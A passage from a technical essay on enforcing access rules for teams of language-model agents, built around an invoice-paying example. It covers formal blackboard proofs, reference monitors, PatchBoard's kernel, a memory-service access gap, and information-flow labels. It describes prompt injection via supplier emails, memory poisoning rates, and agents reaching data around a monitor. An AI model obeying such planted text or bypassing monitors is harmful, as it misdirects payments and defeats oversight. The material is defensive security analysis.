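The specification restricts access very little. Every source may read all open problems and solutions. Marmsoler's text describes the local list as a limit on what a source solves, but the formula limits only which problems it offers to solve. A source could send a "solution" to a problem it knows nothing about without violating any constraint, and the blackboard would have to publish it. A competent source could also send a wrong answer before the right one. The blackboard cannot filter these out because it cannot compute $\textit{solve}$. This was a minor defect in a design for cooperating programs, but a team of agents that reads mail from strangers would need a further constraint on $n_s$.

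Knowledge sources also cannot send each other private messages. The diagram has no line directly connecting them, and under its convention a connection that isn't drawn is forbidden. A rule about who may read the blackboard would mean little if the sources could pass its contents to each other.

### Why every problem gets solved

Marmsoler's theorem is that, given a premise about competent sources, a problem that reaches the blackboard eventually has its correct solution there:

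$$\Box\big(p \in bb.r_p \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond\,(p, \textit{solve}(p)) \in bb.c_s\big)$$

The proof is by induction, so to prove the claim for a problem $p$, we may assume it holds for every smaller problem. For example, $p$ might be "May the company pay this invoice?"

1. The blackboard is always active and lists $p$ as open. By the premise, some source is able to solve $p$.
2. The source receives $p$ through its connection to the blackboard and eventually makes an offer. It needs answers to two subproblems: whether the total matches the purchase order, and whether the account number is the one on file.
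3. The offer reaches the blackboard, which lists both subproblems as open and keeps them there until they are solved.
4. Both are smaller than $p$, so by the assumption their correct solutions eventually appear on the blackboard. If the invoice is in dollars, the first may itself need a currency conversion, but the assumption covers that too.
5. The activation constraint ensures that the source is active when each solution is available, and the connection delivers it.
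6. The source now has everything it asked for. It eventually sends the correct solution to $p$, and the blackboard publishes it.

A problem with no subproblems needs no separate argument, because its source has nothing to wait for. The argument can also be written as a proof by contradiction. If $p$ were never solved, one of its subproblems would never be solved, nor would one of that problem's subproblems, and so on down an endless chain, which a well-founded relation cannot contain.

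The design fails without the requirement that subproblems be smaller. Suppose that one source can confirm the total only after the account number, while another can confirm the account number only after the total. Both make offers and then wait for each other, so the invoice is never paid. In the thesis, Marmsoler calls this requirement well-foundedness and identifies it as a fundamental assumption that earlier descriptions of the blackboard design had left out. Language-model agents could easily violate it, for example by posting "check this invoice" as a subtask of checking the invoice.

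The result is a liveness property, so it sets no deadline and allows wrong solutions in the meantime. A monitor that only stops or refuses operations cannot enforce it. The result also depends on the source eventually giving the correct answer, which nobody can guarantee for a language model. The activation and connection constraints are easier to enforce because the software around the agents can control which agents run and which are connected. For the invoice team, the notation is therefore more useful for stating R1 to R3 than for reusing the theorem.

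### When is a competent source available?

In words, the theorem's premise is that sources are active when required. The printed formula is weaker:

$$\Box\big(\forall p \in bb.o_p:\; \Diamond\,(\exists ks:\; p \in ks.\textit{prob})\big)$$

Here $\textit{prob}$ is the source's local list. The formula requires that a source able to solve $p$ exist, but not that it be active. The word "eventually" adds nothing, because local lists never change and the variable $ks$ ranges over all components, active or not. For example, a currency converter that never becomes active would satisfy the premise. But step 2 of the proof needs a source that receives the problem, and only an active component can receive anything.

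The thesis repairs this by adding activation to the formula:

$$\Box\big(\forall p \in bb.o_p:\; \Diamond\,(\exists ks_{\langle \textit{prob}=p\rangle}:\; \lVert ks \rVert)\big)$$

The subscript restricts the variable to sources that can solve $p$. Marmsoler also proved a version of the theorem in Isabelle, a proof assistant: a person writes the proof and the program checks every step. That version differs again:

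| Version | Premise for each open problem | How long the source is active |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper | A competent source exists | At some step when each solution it needs is on the blackboard |
| Thesis, specification | A competent source becomes active | Again and again after its first activation, and whenever a solution it needs is on the blackboard |
| Thesis, Isabelle theorem | One particular competent source becomes active | From the time it receives the problem until it has sent the solution |

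The Isabelle premise refers to a single source because the formal statement uses an operator that picks one competent source for each problem. This matters for a team that keeps spare agents. If the team has two currency converters and only the one the operator did not pick ever runs, the specification's premise is satisfied but the theorem's is not.

The conclusion is also more exact in Isabelle. The 2017 formula refers to a problem on the port for offers, although that port carries pairs. The Isabelle theorem covers every subproblem that a source has asked for, so the initial question must also reach the blackboard as a request. All versions must assume that a competent source will be available, so the guarantee no longer applies if the only one leaves for good.

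### Components that are active only part of the time

Rules about a component's behavior are harder to interpret when the component is often inactive. A rule such as "after reading an invoice, the Checker sends a status at its next step" presumably refers to the Checker's own steps. In the sample trace, the Checker is active at steps 1 and 2. If it had instead been inactive from step 2 to step 40 and sent the status at step 41, it would still have followed the rule on that reading.

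The thesis makes this precise with an operation called behavior projection. It deletes every step in the whole system's trace at which the component is inactive, and keeps the values at the component's ports for the remaining steps. The result is the component's own trace, which must satisfy its behavior constraints.

If the component stops for good, its own trace is finite, although the constraints are about infinite ones. The thesis then accepts the run if some continuation of the finite trace would satisfy them. Suppose the Checker must "eventually" set a status, but it reads the invoice and never becomes active again. Its one-step trace could have continued with a status, so the run counts as correct behavior by the Checker, even though the supplier gets no decision. The fault, if there is one, lies with whatever was supposed to wake the Checker. A separate fairness constraint has to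 exclude such runs:

$$\Box\big(\lVert ks \rVert \;\rightarrow\; \Box\Diamond\, \lVert ks \rVert\big)$$

Once a source has been active, it must become active again and again. An agent that runs only when triggered is not guaranteed to do this unless someone designs the triggers to ensure it.

Marmsoler developed a calculus for reasoning about these cases, with about 35 rules for introducing and eliminating the logical operators. The simplest rules concern a plain statement about a component's ports, such as "the Checker is sending a status". Suppose we want to establish it for the component at step $n$ of the system:

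- If the component is active at step $n$ or later, it is enough to show that the statement holds at its next active step.
- If the component was active before but never will be again, the statement must hold at the corresponding point of the assumed continuation.
- If the component is never active at all, the whole of its behavior is assumed, and the statement must hold there.

The rules for "eventually", "always" and "until" build on these. Marmsoler implemented the calculus in Isabelle and proved it sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A proof can then use a component's behavior constraints without working through the sleeping periods from scratch.

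### FACTum and the Isabelle proofs

The thesis combines the notation, the calculus and the proof assistant into a method called FACTum. The user writes down the constraints of a design and the guarantee it should provide, in text and diagrams, using a tool that checks the types. The tool then translates them into an Isabelle theory with the guarantee as an unproved theorem. The user writes the proof, and Isabelle checks it.

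The thesis builds its designs on one another, starting with the Singleton, in which one component is always active and is the only one of its type. The publisher-subscriber design adds subscribers, which register for certain events and receive messages about them. A blackboard is a kind of publisher, and a knowledge source is a kind of subscriber whose offer $(p, P)$ also serves as a subscription to the solutions for $P$. The blackboard proof can therefore reuse the results that there is only one blackboard and that an active subscriber receives the messages for which it has registered.

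This structure also changes the reading rules. In the 2017 paper, every active source is connected to the channel of solutions. The publisher-subscriber version requires that connection only when the blackboard publishes a solution to which the source has subscribed. It doesn't forbid other connections, but a designer could forbid them and the sources would still receive everything the proof requires. R2 is likewise meant to limit the Reader to what it needs for its work, which doesn't include bank details.

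The main lemma of the blackboard proof, which contains the induction, took 391 lines of Isabelle code, and the final theorem follows from it in one line. The Isabelle proof is much longer than the one-paragraph proof in the 2017 paper, and writing it takes skill. Marmsoler argues that the effort is worthwhile for a general design because the result applies to every system that satisfies the design's constraints. The proof does not fix the number of knowledge sources, so it covers teams of any size, and there are other ways to do this.

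Formal proof can also show which constraints are missing or superfluous. The thesis found 16 constraints across four designs, and it calls two of them fundamental although no earlier description had mentioned them. If a proof never uses a constraint, a designer can drop it without losing the guarantee. A constraint that the proof does use may still be unnecessary, because another proof could do without it.

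### Components that do not follow the rules

The blackboard theorem assumes that all sources behave as specified. The largest case study in the thesis, on a blockchain, drops this assumption. A blockchain is a growing list of records, and every participant keeps a copy. Trusted nodes always adopt the longest list they receive and only add to it. Untrusted nodes may adopt any list they receive and delete records from its end, but they too can add only one record at a time.

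Marmsoler proved that once enough later records have confirmed an entry, untrusted nodes cannot remove it from the trusted copies. The proof takes roughly 3,000 lines of Isabelle script and depends on a limit on how fast untrusted nodes add records compared with trusted ones. A weaker limit, of one trusted addition after every few untrusted ones, is not enough, because the untrusted nodes can slowly build a longer list of their own, which the trusted nodes will eventually adopt.

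This case is closer to that of an invoice team whose Reader may be under an attacker's influence. The method can allow such a component a wide range of behavior and still prove that the guarantee holds, but the proof requires an assumption about the attacker. Marmsoler concedes that the assumption about relative speed is hard to verify in practice, because one would need to control what the untrusted nodes can do. R1 is easier in this respect because it requires no assumption about the Reader's behavior if the store never connects the Reader to the status field.

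### Limits of the method

Marmsoler lists generality as both a strength and a weakness. The model leaves out who starts a component and how messages travel, so one proof can cover many systems. The designer has to add those details where they matter, such as when a trigger might come from the wrong agent. Writing the constraints in logic also does not ensure that they are consistent. This is a serious risk, because if two constraints contradict each other, no trace satisfies both, and every theorem about the system is vacuously true. The 2017 paper tests the approach only on the blackboard example and calls for applications to more realistic specifications.

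According to the thesis, architects rarely have training in proof assistants, so for now the method is mainly for researchers. Model checking requires less expertise, and Marmsoler and Degenhardt used the model checker NuSMV on design patterns in 2017. But this kind of model checker explores a definite state machine, and a blackboard design doesn't specify how many sources there are or how they work internally.

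The two methods could be combined. A person would prove once in Isabelle that the general design provides its guarantee, and an automatic tool would check that a particular system satisfies the design's constraints. Marmsoler envisages a repository of proved designs whose guarantees an architect could reuse, but leaves the automatic check to future work. Until someone carries out that check, the theorem applies only to the blackboard design, not to any program built from it.

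## How are the rules enforced when the agents are language models?

Marmsoler's blackboard theorem assumes that every component obeys its constraints. A language model may not, so the invoice company needs software that enforces R1, R2 and R3 whatever its agents write. Anthropic's memory stores have an "instructions" setting, which the agent reads as text, and an "access" setting, which the file system enforces.

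A language model may not follow its instructions. It receives the company's instruction "never set the status" and the supplier's email as parts of one long text, and both affect what it writes next. Training makes a model more likely to follow the company than the email, but some wording of the email may still override the instruction, and nobody can test every wording. The access setting applies after the model has made its choice, so the email cannot influence the setting.

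### What a reference monitor needs

A reference monitor, like the one in Bessani and colleagues' tuple space, protects the data only if every path to the data goes through it. If the Reader can also run shell commands and finds the database password in a file, it can bypass any check on the official interface. Anthropic's stores can have the same weakness. People can edit them through a programming interface as well as through the agent's file system, so a read-only setting in the file system would not stop an agent with a key to that interface from editing them.

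The agents must also be unable to change the monitor. Agents that write code can change files, so the monitor's program and its table of permissions must be kept in folders the agents cannot edit.

Finally, the monitor must be able to identify the sender of each request. Lampson's design ensured this with sender names that no sender could alter. Teams of language-model agents easily lose this protection because several agents often run inside one program that connects to the database with one password. The database then cannot distinguish the Reader's requests from the Checker's.

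It helps if the monitor is a short, ordinary program, because people can read and test it. If the monitor were itself a language model, an email that persuades the Reader might also persuade the monitor.

### PatchBoard's blueprint

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and Wang, 2026) puts a monitor of this kind between a team of language-model agents and their shared store. The store is one document in JSON, a text format in which every value has a path, such as /invoices/17/status. Agents can change the document only by proposing a patch, which is a list of changes with a path for each. A program called the kernel decides whether to apply the patch.

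The rules come from a blueprint, which describes the whole team of agents. A language model called the Architect runs once, before any other agent, and writes the blueprint from the user's request. The blueprint defines the store's schema, which is its fields and their types. It gives each agent a read contract, a write contract and a limit on how much text the agent will see. It also contains workflow rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an action. The trigger is always a change that the kernel has already accepted.

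For the invoice team, the main part of a blueprint could look like this:

| Agent | May read | May write | Starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | mail, invoice | invoice | new mail appears in the store |
| Checker | invoice, status, bank details | status | an invoice changes |
| Payer | invoice, status, bank details | payment | the status changes, and the approved version is the current one |

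Before each call, the kernel builds a view for the agent from the fields in that agent's read contract. Long collections appear as summaries with identifiers, and the agent can ask for particular items. The bank details never enter the Reader's prompt, so R2 doesn't depend on the Reader's compliance.

### How the kernel accepts or refuses a write

Suppose invoice 17 is at version 1 and its change has started the Checker. The Checker finds no fault and proposes to set the status to "approved, version 1". Let $S$ be the current store, $\Delta$ the proposed patch, and $W_a$ the write contract of agent $a$. The kernel applies the patch to a temporary copy, which gives $\hat S$, or $\bot$ if the patch cannot be applied. It accepts the patch if

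$$\text{Syntax}(\Delta) \wedge \text{Auth}(\Delta, W_a) \wedge (\hat S \neq \bot) \wedge \text{Valid}_\Sigma(\hat S) \wedge \text{Inv}_B(S, \Delta, \hat S)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the schema and $\text{Inv}_B$ stands for any further invariants in the blueprint. The table shows what happens to the Checker's patch and to the same patch from a Reader that has followed instructions in a planted email.

| Condition | Proposed by the Checker | Proposed by the Reader |
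|---|---|---|
| Syntax: the patch is well formed and uses only permitted operations | holds | holds |
| Auth: the write contract covers every path in the patch | holds | fails, because the status is not in the Reader's contract |
| The patch can be applied to the copy | holds | – |
| Valid: the new store has the right fields and types | holds | – |
| Inv: an approval names the current version of the invoice | holds, because the current version is 1 | – |

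The kernel knows which agent made each proposal because it called that agent itself.

A patch can add an item, replace a value or test a value. Removal is off by default. A test changes nothing, but the whole patch fails if the value is not the expected one. The Checker can therefore begin its patch by testing that the invoice is still at version 1. Because it can also omit this test, R3 should rely on the invariant, which the kernel checks every time. The invariant needs reliable version numbers. $\text{Inv}_B$ can compare the store before and after a patch, so a further invariant could refuse any change to an invoice that does not raise its version by one.

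Zhang and colleagues describe the kernel as checking every target path against the write contract. Taken literally, this would stop the Checker from testing an invoice that it may only read. But exempting tests from the check would let the Reader guess an account number, test it, and learn whether the guess was right. The kernel should instead check tests against the read contract.

After accepting the Checker's patch, the kernel commits it, making the temporary copy the real store. The log records the agent, the event that started it, the patch, and short digital fingerprints of the view the agent saw and of the resulting store. The scheduler then looks for workflow rules that match the change and puts the Payer in the queue.

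The Reader's patch fails and leaves the store unchanged, so no workflow rule can fire and the Payer does not start. The log records the patch and the stage at which it failed, and the Reader may see the reason in its next view. A patch succeeds or fails as a whole, so if the Reader had combined the forged status with a genuine change to the invoice, it would have to propose that change again.

The kernel also counts failures. After several invalid patches in a row, or when the store keeps returning to the same state, it can call in a verifier, show the agent less, or stop that branch of the work. This limits the harm a confused agent can do. However, an attacker who can keep steering the Reader into forbidden writes may be able to trigger these responses and stop the invoices without violating any of R1 to R3.

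### Where the guarantee depends on details

If the initial store fits the schema and every commit preserves the fit, then by induction every later state fits it too. Zhang and colleagues make this argument on the condition that the blueprint is valid and the kernel is correct. The argument also requires that only commits change the store. In their pseudocode, the step that reacts to repeated failures returns a new store and a new queue, and no check follows. The reactions they list don't need to change the store, so this may be loose notation, but anyone who builds such a kernel should make sure that this step can't change the store without a check.

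The pseudocode also checks a workflow rule's condition when it adds an agent to the queue, but not when it removes the agent. If the Reader commits a new amount in between, the Payer starts with an outdated approval, which is one of several timing problems that access rules alone do not solve. An invariant could still make the kernel reject the Payer's entry in the payment field, but this would be too late if the Payer had its own connection to the bank, because it could bypass the monitor. The company should instead have ordinary software send the money after the kernel has committed a payment.

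### What the experiments measured

The main test used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, such as putting a clean apple on the dining table. Zhang and colleagues compared PatchBoard with teams built in LangGraph, a framework that represents agents as steps in a graph with shared state, and in Flock, a blackboard framework. They ran each system five times on each of 126 games, which gave 630 matched episodes per system. All the systems used the same model, Qwen-plus, and had 20 steps to finish.

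| System | Episodes solved | Success rate | Tokens per solved episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 of 630 | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock | 388 of 630 | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph | 194 of 630 | 30.8% | 368,300 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the number used measures cost. The differences are large, but the teams were also organized differently. The LangGraph team had a supervisor with a planner, an actor and a critic, while the Flock team had only a planner and an executor. Another arrangement in either framework might have done better.

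Two further comparisons better isolate the effect of the kernel. A plain blackboard and one with structured JSON both solved fewer episodes than PatchBoard, so a shared store alone does not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of PatchBoard one at a time. The largest losses came from removing the patches and schema, which more than doubled the cost per success, and from removing the limited views. The other parts mattered less, as one would expect in a game without an attacker, where permissions prevent only accidents.

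Limited views seem useful even when there is nothing to hide. Among view limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 characters, the smallest gave the best combination of success and cost. The checks used few tokens. In one typical episode, the schema fragments, views and patch instructions took up 1.5 percent of the total.

The fault injection test bears more directly on safety. Zhang and colleagues injected 200 faults of each kind into PatchBoard and the two simpler blackboards. The first four rows show how often the fault got into the store, and the last row shows how often the system stopped a team that was repeating itself without making progress.

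| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong path or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorized write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Endless loop stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The structured blackboard blocked most of the malformed entries but only about half of the unauthorized writes, because a forbidden write can be well formed. PatchBoard let none through. Zero in 200 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2 percent, but the design is better evidence than the count, because the kernel compares a path with a list regardless of why the model proposed the write.

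PatchBoard still accepted 43 percent of false claims. A question-answering study also suggests this weakness. It used 240 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. PatchBoard, LangGraph and Flock answered about equally well, but Flock, which has no kernel like PatchBoard's, made the fewest unsupported claims. Zhang and colleagues present this study as showing a limit of their method, since a claim can fit the schema and still be false.

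### A model wrote the blueprint

The kernel guarantees that agents follow the blueprint, but whether they follow R1 depends on what the Architect, a language model, wrote in it. Before work begins, the kernel checks that the blueprint names only declared agents and existing paths, that the limits are finite and that the workflow rules have the right form. A blueprint that lets the Reader write the status passes all of these checks, and the kernel would then enforce the wrong rule. The invariants do not provide an independent check, because they come from the same blueprint.

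The Architect gives an attacker less opportunity than the Reader does, because it runs once and sees only the user's request. But if the company pasted a supplier's email into that request, the email could influence the whole team's permissions.

The obvious remedy is for a person to write the blueprint once and reuse it. This may reduce performance, since generated schemas did better than fixed ones in ALFWorld, but the loss seems small for a task as regular as paying invoices. Alternatively, a model could draft the blueprint and an ordinary program could test it before use. R1 requires that only the Checker's write contract contain the status, and R2 requires that the Reader's read contract not contain the bank details. R3 requires that only one workflow rule start the Payer, and that this rule have the right condition. A short program can check these requirements and what each agent can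 reach through the triggers.

### A path that skipped the check

In PatchBoard, a research prototype, all writes go through one function, but a commercial service has many entry points, and each must apply the same rule. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this requirement on MemClaw, a memory service already in production. Three of the five authors work for the vendor, Caura.ai, and the group also built the test program, ArgusFleet. They acknowledge that they measured their own product and did not compare it with any other.

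MemClaw divides each customer, or tenant, into fleets of agents. A memory can be visible to one agent, one fleet or the whole tenant. The condition that reading must satisfy is

$$m \in \text{result}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{auth}(a, s_m, G)$$

Agent $a$ may receive memory $m$ only if the policy $G$ entitles $a$ to see memories with the scope $s_m$. This condition must hold for every way of reading memories. MemClaw has at least two, since an agent can search for memories by meaning or fetch one by its identifier.

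The service's gateway identified each calling agent from its key, attached the agent's name to the request, and deleted any name the caller had supplied. But the function that fetched a memory by identifier ignored the name and compared only the tenant, so an agent could fetch any memory within its tenant if it knew the identifier. Nobody had decided to grant that access. On 30 May 2026, an agent whose trust level limited it to its own fleet fetched a memory that belonged to another fleet. In the invoice company, a Reader that came across the identifier of a bank record could have fetched the record, regardless of the search rules.

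The operator fixed the function the next day. In a new test with 96 requests, all 36 attempts by low-trust agents to read across fleets failed, while all 36 by agents with the necessary trust level succeeded. A refused request now gets the reply "not found", so the caller does not learn that the memory exists. The only evidence for the original gap is a few dated requests and a reading of the code, since nobody can reproduce it on the repaired service.

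It is less clear whether agents can get memories from other fleets by searching. In 72 of 164 cases, a search restricted to one fleet returned a memory from another. These searches used a key for the whole tenant, so they do not prove that an agent could do the same with its own key. A separate experiment found no leaks in 80 searches by agents from other fleets. Margalit and colleagues report no test that would explain the difference. The repair gave the fetching function the same filter that searching already had.

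The service also has no permission that covers only the ordinary task of moving a memory to another agent. The move requires trust level 3, even within a fleet, and that level also allows writing in other fleets.

### Provenance and the duplicate filter

Margalit and colleagues had more success with provenance, the record of who wrote an entry and what it was derived from. They wrote 50 chains of four memories each, in which an observation led to a hypothesis, then a mitigation, then a verification. Starting from the last memory in each chain, ArgusFleet reconstructed all 50 with the correct writer at every step, and a typical step took about 0.3 seconds. Earlier runs had lost parts of some chains because the service rejects writes above ten a second, so the final run stayed below that rate. A busy team would need to retry rejected writes to avoid gaps in its records.

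ArgusFleet supplied the links itself by naming the earlier memory in each new one. The result shows that the service keeps the links it receives. If an agent left out a source or named the wrong one, the chain would look just as tidy.

The last experiment found a check that rejected too many memories. MemClaw has a filter that runs before each write and rejects a new memory if it is almost identical to an old one. After the write, a detector checks whether the new memory contradicts an old one and, if so, marks the old one as outdated. "Invoice 17 is for €900" and "Invoice 17 is for €9,000" are nearly the same text, so if the second is written to correct the first, the filter may reject it before the detector runs. The store would then still show €900 as the current amount, and the Payer would pay it without breaking R1, R2 or R3.

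In the experiment, the filter rejected 206 of 400 writes. Both members of a contradictory pair passed the filter 90 times, and the detector handled all 90 correctly. Some of the rejected texts were real duplicates, because the test program had a limited stock of sentences, and the experiment does not separate these from texts wrongly rejected as duplicates. For memories that state a fact in structured form, Margalit and colleagues suggest running the detector first or making the filter more lenient. A store with a separate field for the amount, like the invoice team's, avoids the problem because a correction replaces the old value and no program has to judge whether two sentences are similar.

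### When a model decides what is private

In MemClaw, the writer or an administrator determines who may see a memory. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a system from Microsoft in which a language model decides. It reads each new memory and labels it public or private. The search index then applies a fixed rule. User $u$ may retrieve memory $m$ if

$$(v_m = \text{public}) \;\vee\; (v_m = \text{private} \wedge u_m = u)$$

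where $v_m$ is the label and $u_m$ is the owner. The index removes other users' private memories before it compares any text, so no cleverly worded search can bring them up.

If the index works, this guarantees that no other user retrieves a memory labelled private, but it protects private information only when the label is right. Johnson and colleagues tested five models on 672 interactions generated by GPT-4o and checked by people. Average label accuracy ranged from 89.5 percent with Llama 3.3 to 96.0 percent with GPT-5.4.

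The percentage also combines two mistakes of unequal severity. Labelling a team deadline private is a nuisance, while labelling a bank account public exposes it to everyone. About 73 percent of the memories in the test set are private, so a program that labelled everything private would score roughly 73 percent and leak nothing. The number of private memories labelled public would be a better measure of safety, especially when someone is trying to cause such mistakes. The model's prompt lists organizational announcements as a sign of public information, so a supplier might get a text labelled public by phrasing it as an announcement. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but the decision would still depend on text that outsiders can write.

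Johnson and colleagues argue that automatic labels save users from having to mark each memory. This is an advantage in open conversation, where nobody can predict what people will mention. But the invoice company knows in advance which field will hold the bank details, so it can mark that field as private.

AIM couldn't enforce R2 in any case, because its rule mentions users but not agents. If the Reader and the Checker both work for the same accountant, each can retrieve what the other stored for that accountant. It is also doubtful that AIM could enforce R1. Johnson and colleagues state in their method that only a memory's creator can change it, even if it is public, but they list among the limitations that anyone can edit public memories. Their algorithm fits the second statement, since it lets a user update or delete any memory that the user may see.

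### What current frameworks enforce by default

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works in *Always-On Agents* and concluded that researchers have paid less attention to controlling stored information than to storing and finding it. Similarly, most defaults in widely available products favour sharing.

In CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, all agents in a team share its memory unless a developer gives an agent its own (*Memory*). Google Cloud's Agent Development Kit makes any value without a special prefix visible to every agent in the session. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, shares the store among all callers of a deployment until the developer adds authentication and a handler that separates users. Zep, another memory service, has a project-wide mode in which every authenticated user can search every shared graph of data in the project. It also has a mode that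 denies access by default, but on its managed cloud this mode is available only to enterprise customers with policy-based access control.

Many of the available restrictions are too coarse for R1. Letta lets several agents share a block of memory and can make it read-only, but only for all of them at once. The Checker has to write the status and the Payer has to read it, so if they shared a block, the Payer could also change the status. LangChain's handler separates users, which does not help when all three agents work for the same user. Developers can do better by giving each agent different tools. LangChain's *How to Use Memory Tools* shows two agents that search a common area while each writes only to its own, because the developer sets the area when creating the tool. This works as long as the agent has no other route to the store, but in LangGraph the code of any step in the graph can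 access it.

CrewAI has a weakness in how it identifies callers. A private memory appears only in searches that give its source, such as "user:alice". But the calling code supplies that value, and another option includes all private memories regardless of source. This can be safe if the code takes the value from a verified login. If the model fills it in, instructions in an email could lead it to enter "user:alice". CrewAI's read-only views are firmer, because writing through one raises an error.

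Amazon's cloud service now has the parts of a reference monitor, but customers have to switch them on. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announces a gateway that verifies the caller's signed credentials and then applies written policies to 12 memory operations. The gateway moves the check out of the application's code, so each developer doesn't have to remember to include it. The customer must still ensure that agents can reach the memory only through the gateway. Separate AWS guidance recommends giving each agent its own role, with access only to the areas it needs.

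The invoice company could enforce R1 and R2 with Anthropic's stores, although access there applies to a whole store and is read-write by default. It would need a separate store for each of the four fields:

| Agent | Invoices | Status | Bank details | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | read-write | not attached | not attached | not attached |
| Checker | read-only | read-write | read-only | not attached |
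| Payer | read-only | read-only | read-only | read-write |

Stores can be attached only at the start of a session, so an agent cannot get access to another one midway. These settings cannot enforce R3, because they cannot compare the approved version with the current one or start an agent. The company would have to write its own program between the status store and the Payer to make that comparison.

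## Can agents keep every access rule and still do harm through what they write?

Suppose the company enforces R1, R2 and R3 perfectly. It owes a supplier €900 and has a purchase order for that amount, but the supplier's email asks for €9,000 and includes a remark meant to reassure whoever checks it. The run could go like this:

1. The Reader takes in the email and writes invoice 17, version 1, with the remark in it.
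2. The Checker reads the invoice, the purchase order and the bank details.
3. The Checker writes "approved, version 1".
4. The Payer starts and pays €9,000.

Only the Checker wrote the status, the Reader never read the bank details, and the approval covers the current text. PatchBoard's kernel would also accept the invoice, because a false statement can fit the schema.

The model receives instructions and data as one text, so the remark can sway the Checker just as a planted email can steer the Reader. The store makes the remark harder to spot, because the Checker sees an entry from another agent and no sign that a stranger wrote the words.

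In tests, the success of memory poisoning varied widely with the model and the kind of memory. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's memory in one session takes effect in a later one. With a searchable memory and no defence, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time against Kimi-K2.5, 20 percent against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a different kind of memory, every attack on Kimi-K2.5 failed. A company whose tests show no successful attacks could therefore become vulnerable by changing the model or the memory.

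### Comparing two runs

Did the remark cause the approval? To find out, we need a second run in which only the remark is different.

| Run | Purchase order | Amount on invoice | Remark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €900 | €9,000 | none | rejected |
| B | €900 | €9,000 | reassuring | approved |

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, is a condition on such pairs. For the Checker, it requires that for any two runs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$

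$$\text{trusted}(\rho_1) = \text{trusted}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{status}(\rho_1) = \text{status}(\rho_2)$$

where "trusted" stands for all inputs from the company itself. Runs A and B have the same trusted inputs but different statuses, so together they violate the condition.

Neither run violates noninterference by itself. A Checker that rejected every invoice would produce run A whatever the remark, and one that approved every invoice would produce run B. Both Checkers satisfy noninterference. A single trace is therefore never enough to show a violation, which is why the monitors in Schneider's result cannot enforce this condition.

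The same comparison gives a stricter version of R2. We change the bank details, keep everything else the same, and require that the Reader see no difference. The comments field containing copied account numbers fails this test, because two runs with different numbers produce different comments.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ by chance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) instead requires that changing the untrusted input leave the probability of each observable outcome the same, apart from differences in whether a run finishes. A tester can approximate this check by running the Checker many times with and without the remark. A clear difference in how often outcomes occur is evidence of influence, but a tester who finds none learns little about remarks they did not try.

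Full noninterference is also too strict here. The amount comes from the supplier, and the company wants it to affect the status. A more suitable condition lets the invoice matter only through a fixed comparison with the company's records:

$$\text{trusted}(\rho_1) = \text{trusted}(\rho_2) \,\wedge\, \text{match}(\rho_1) = \text{match}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{status}(\rho_1) = \text{status}(\rho_2)$$

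Here "match" records whether the amount and account number agree with those on file. Runs A and B still violate the condition, because in both runs the amount differs from the one on file.

Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for their memory system. Untrusted content can reach the protected agent only through a gate, which displays the exact value to a person or a checking model for approval. If two runs have the same user inputs and random choices, and the gate displays the same things and makes the same decisions in both, the agent behaves identically even if the hidden content differs. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, but the theorem does not establish whether the approvals are wise.

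### How labels combine

Nobody can run every decision twice, so practical systems approximate noninterference by recording where data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists the people allowed to read it. For the invoice team, the confidentiality label would list agents instead.

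Data derived from several sources gets a combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only those who may read every source may read the result. Writing $I$ for integrity and $R$ for the set of readers, with trusted below untrusted, we get

$$(I_1, R_1) \sqcup (I_2, R_2) = (\max(I_1, I_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

This is what happens when the Checker reads an invoice together with the bank details:

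| Entry | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 17 | untrusted | Reader, Checker, Payer |
| Bank details | trusted | Checker, Payer |
| Anything the Checker writes after reading both | untrusted | Checker, Payer |

The last row closes the gap in R2. If the Checker tries to write in a comments field that the Reader can see, the software blocks the write because the Reader is not among the permitted readers. This applies whether the comment quotes the account number, paraphrases it or doesn't mention it.

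But the status is now untrusted as well. One of the policies Costa and colleagues propose allows an action with serious consequences only if trusted data led to it, so under that policy the Payer would never pay anyone. Labels are assigned on the assumption that everything an agent has read may have influenced everything it writes afterwards. This is safe but crude, and a system that has to act on outside information needs some way to upgrade a label, which is called endorsement.

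Costa and colleagues suggest considering how much information a result can carry. If a separate model reads the invoice and may answer only yes or no, an attacker controls at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. This works when the answer only helps an agent plan its next step. It doesn't help the invoice company, because a dishonest supplier needs to control only that one answer. The company would do better to endorse the result of a short program that compares the amounts and account numbers.

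### How a summary loses its label

Labels are easy to maintain when a program only copies data, but models paraphrase and combine what they read. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies this as a way for labels to get lost. Suppose the Archivist reads fifty invoices and saves a note that a certain supplier's bills need no further checks. The store records the Archivist as the writer. If the company trusts the Archivist, the note looks trustworthy, although the claim came from the supplier.

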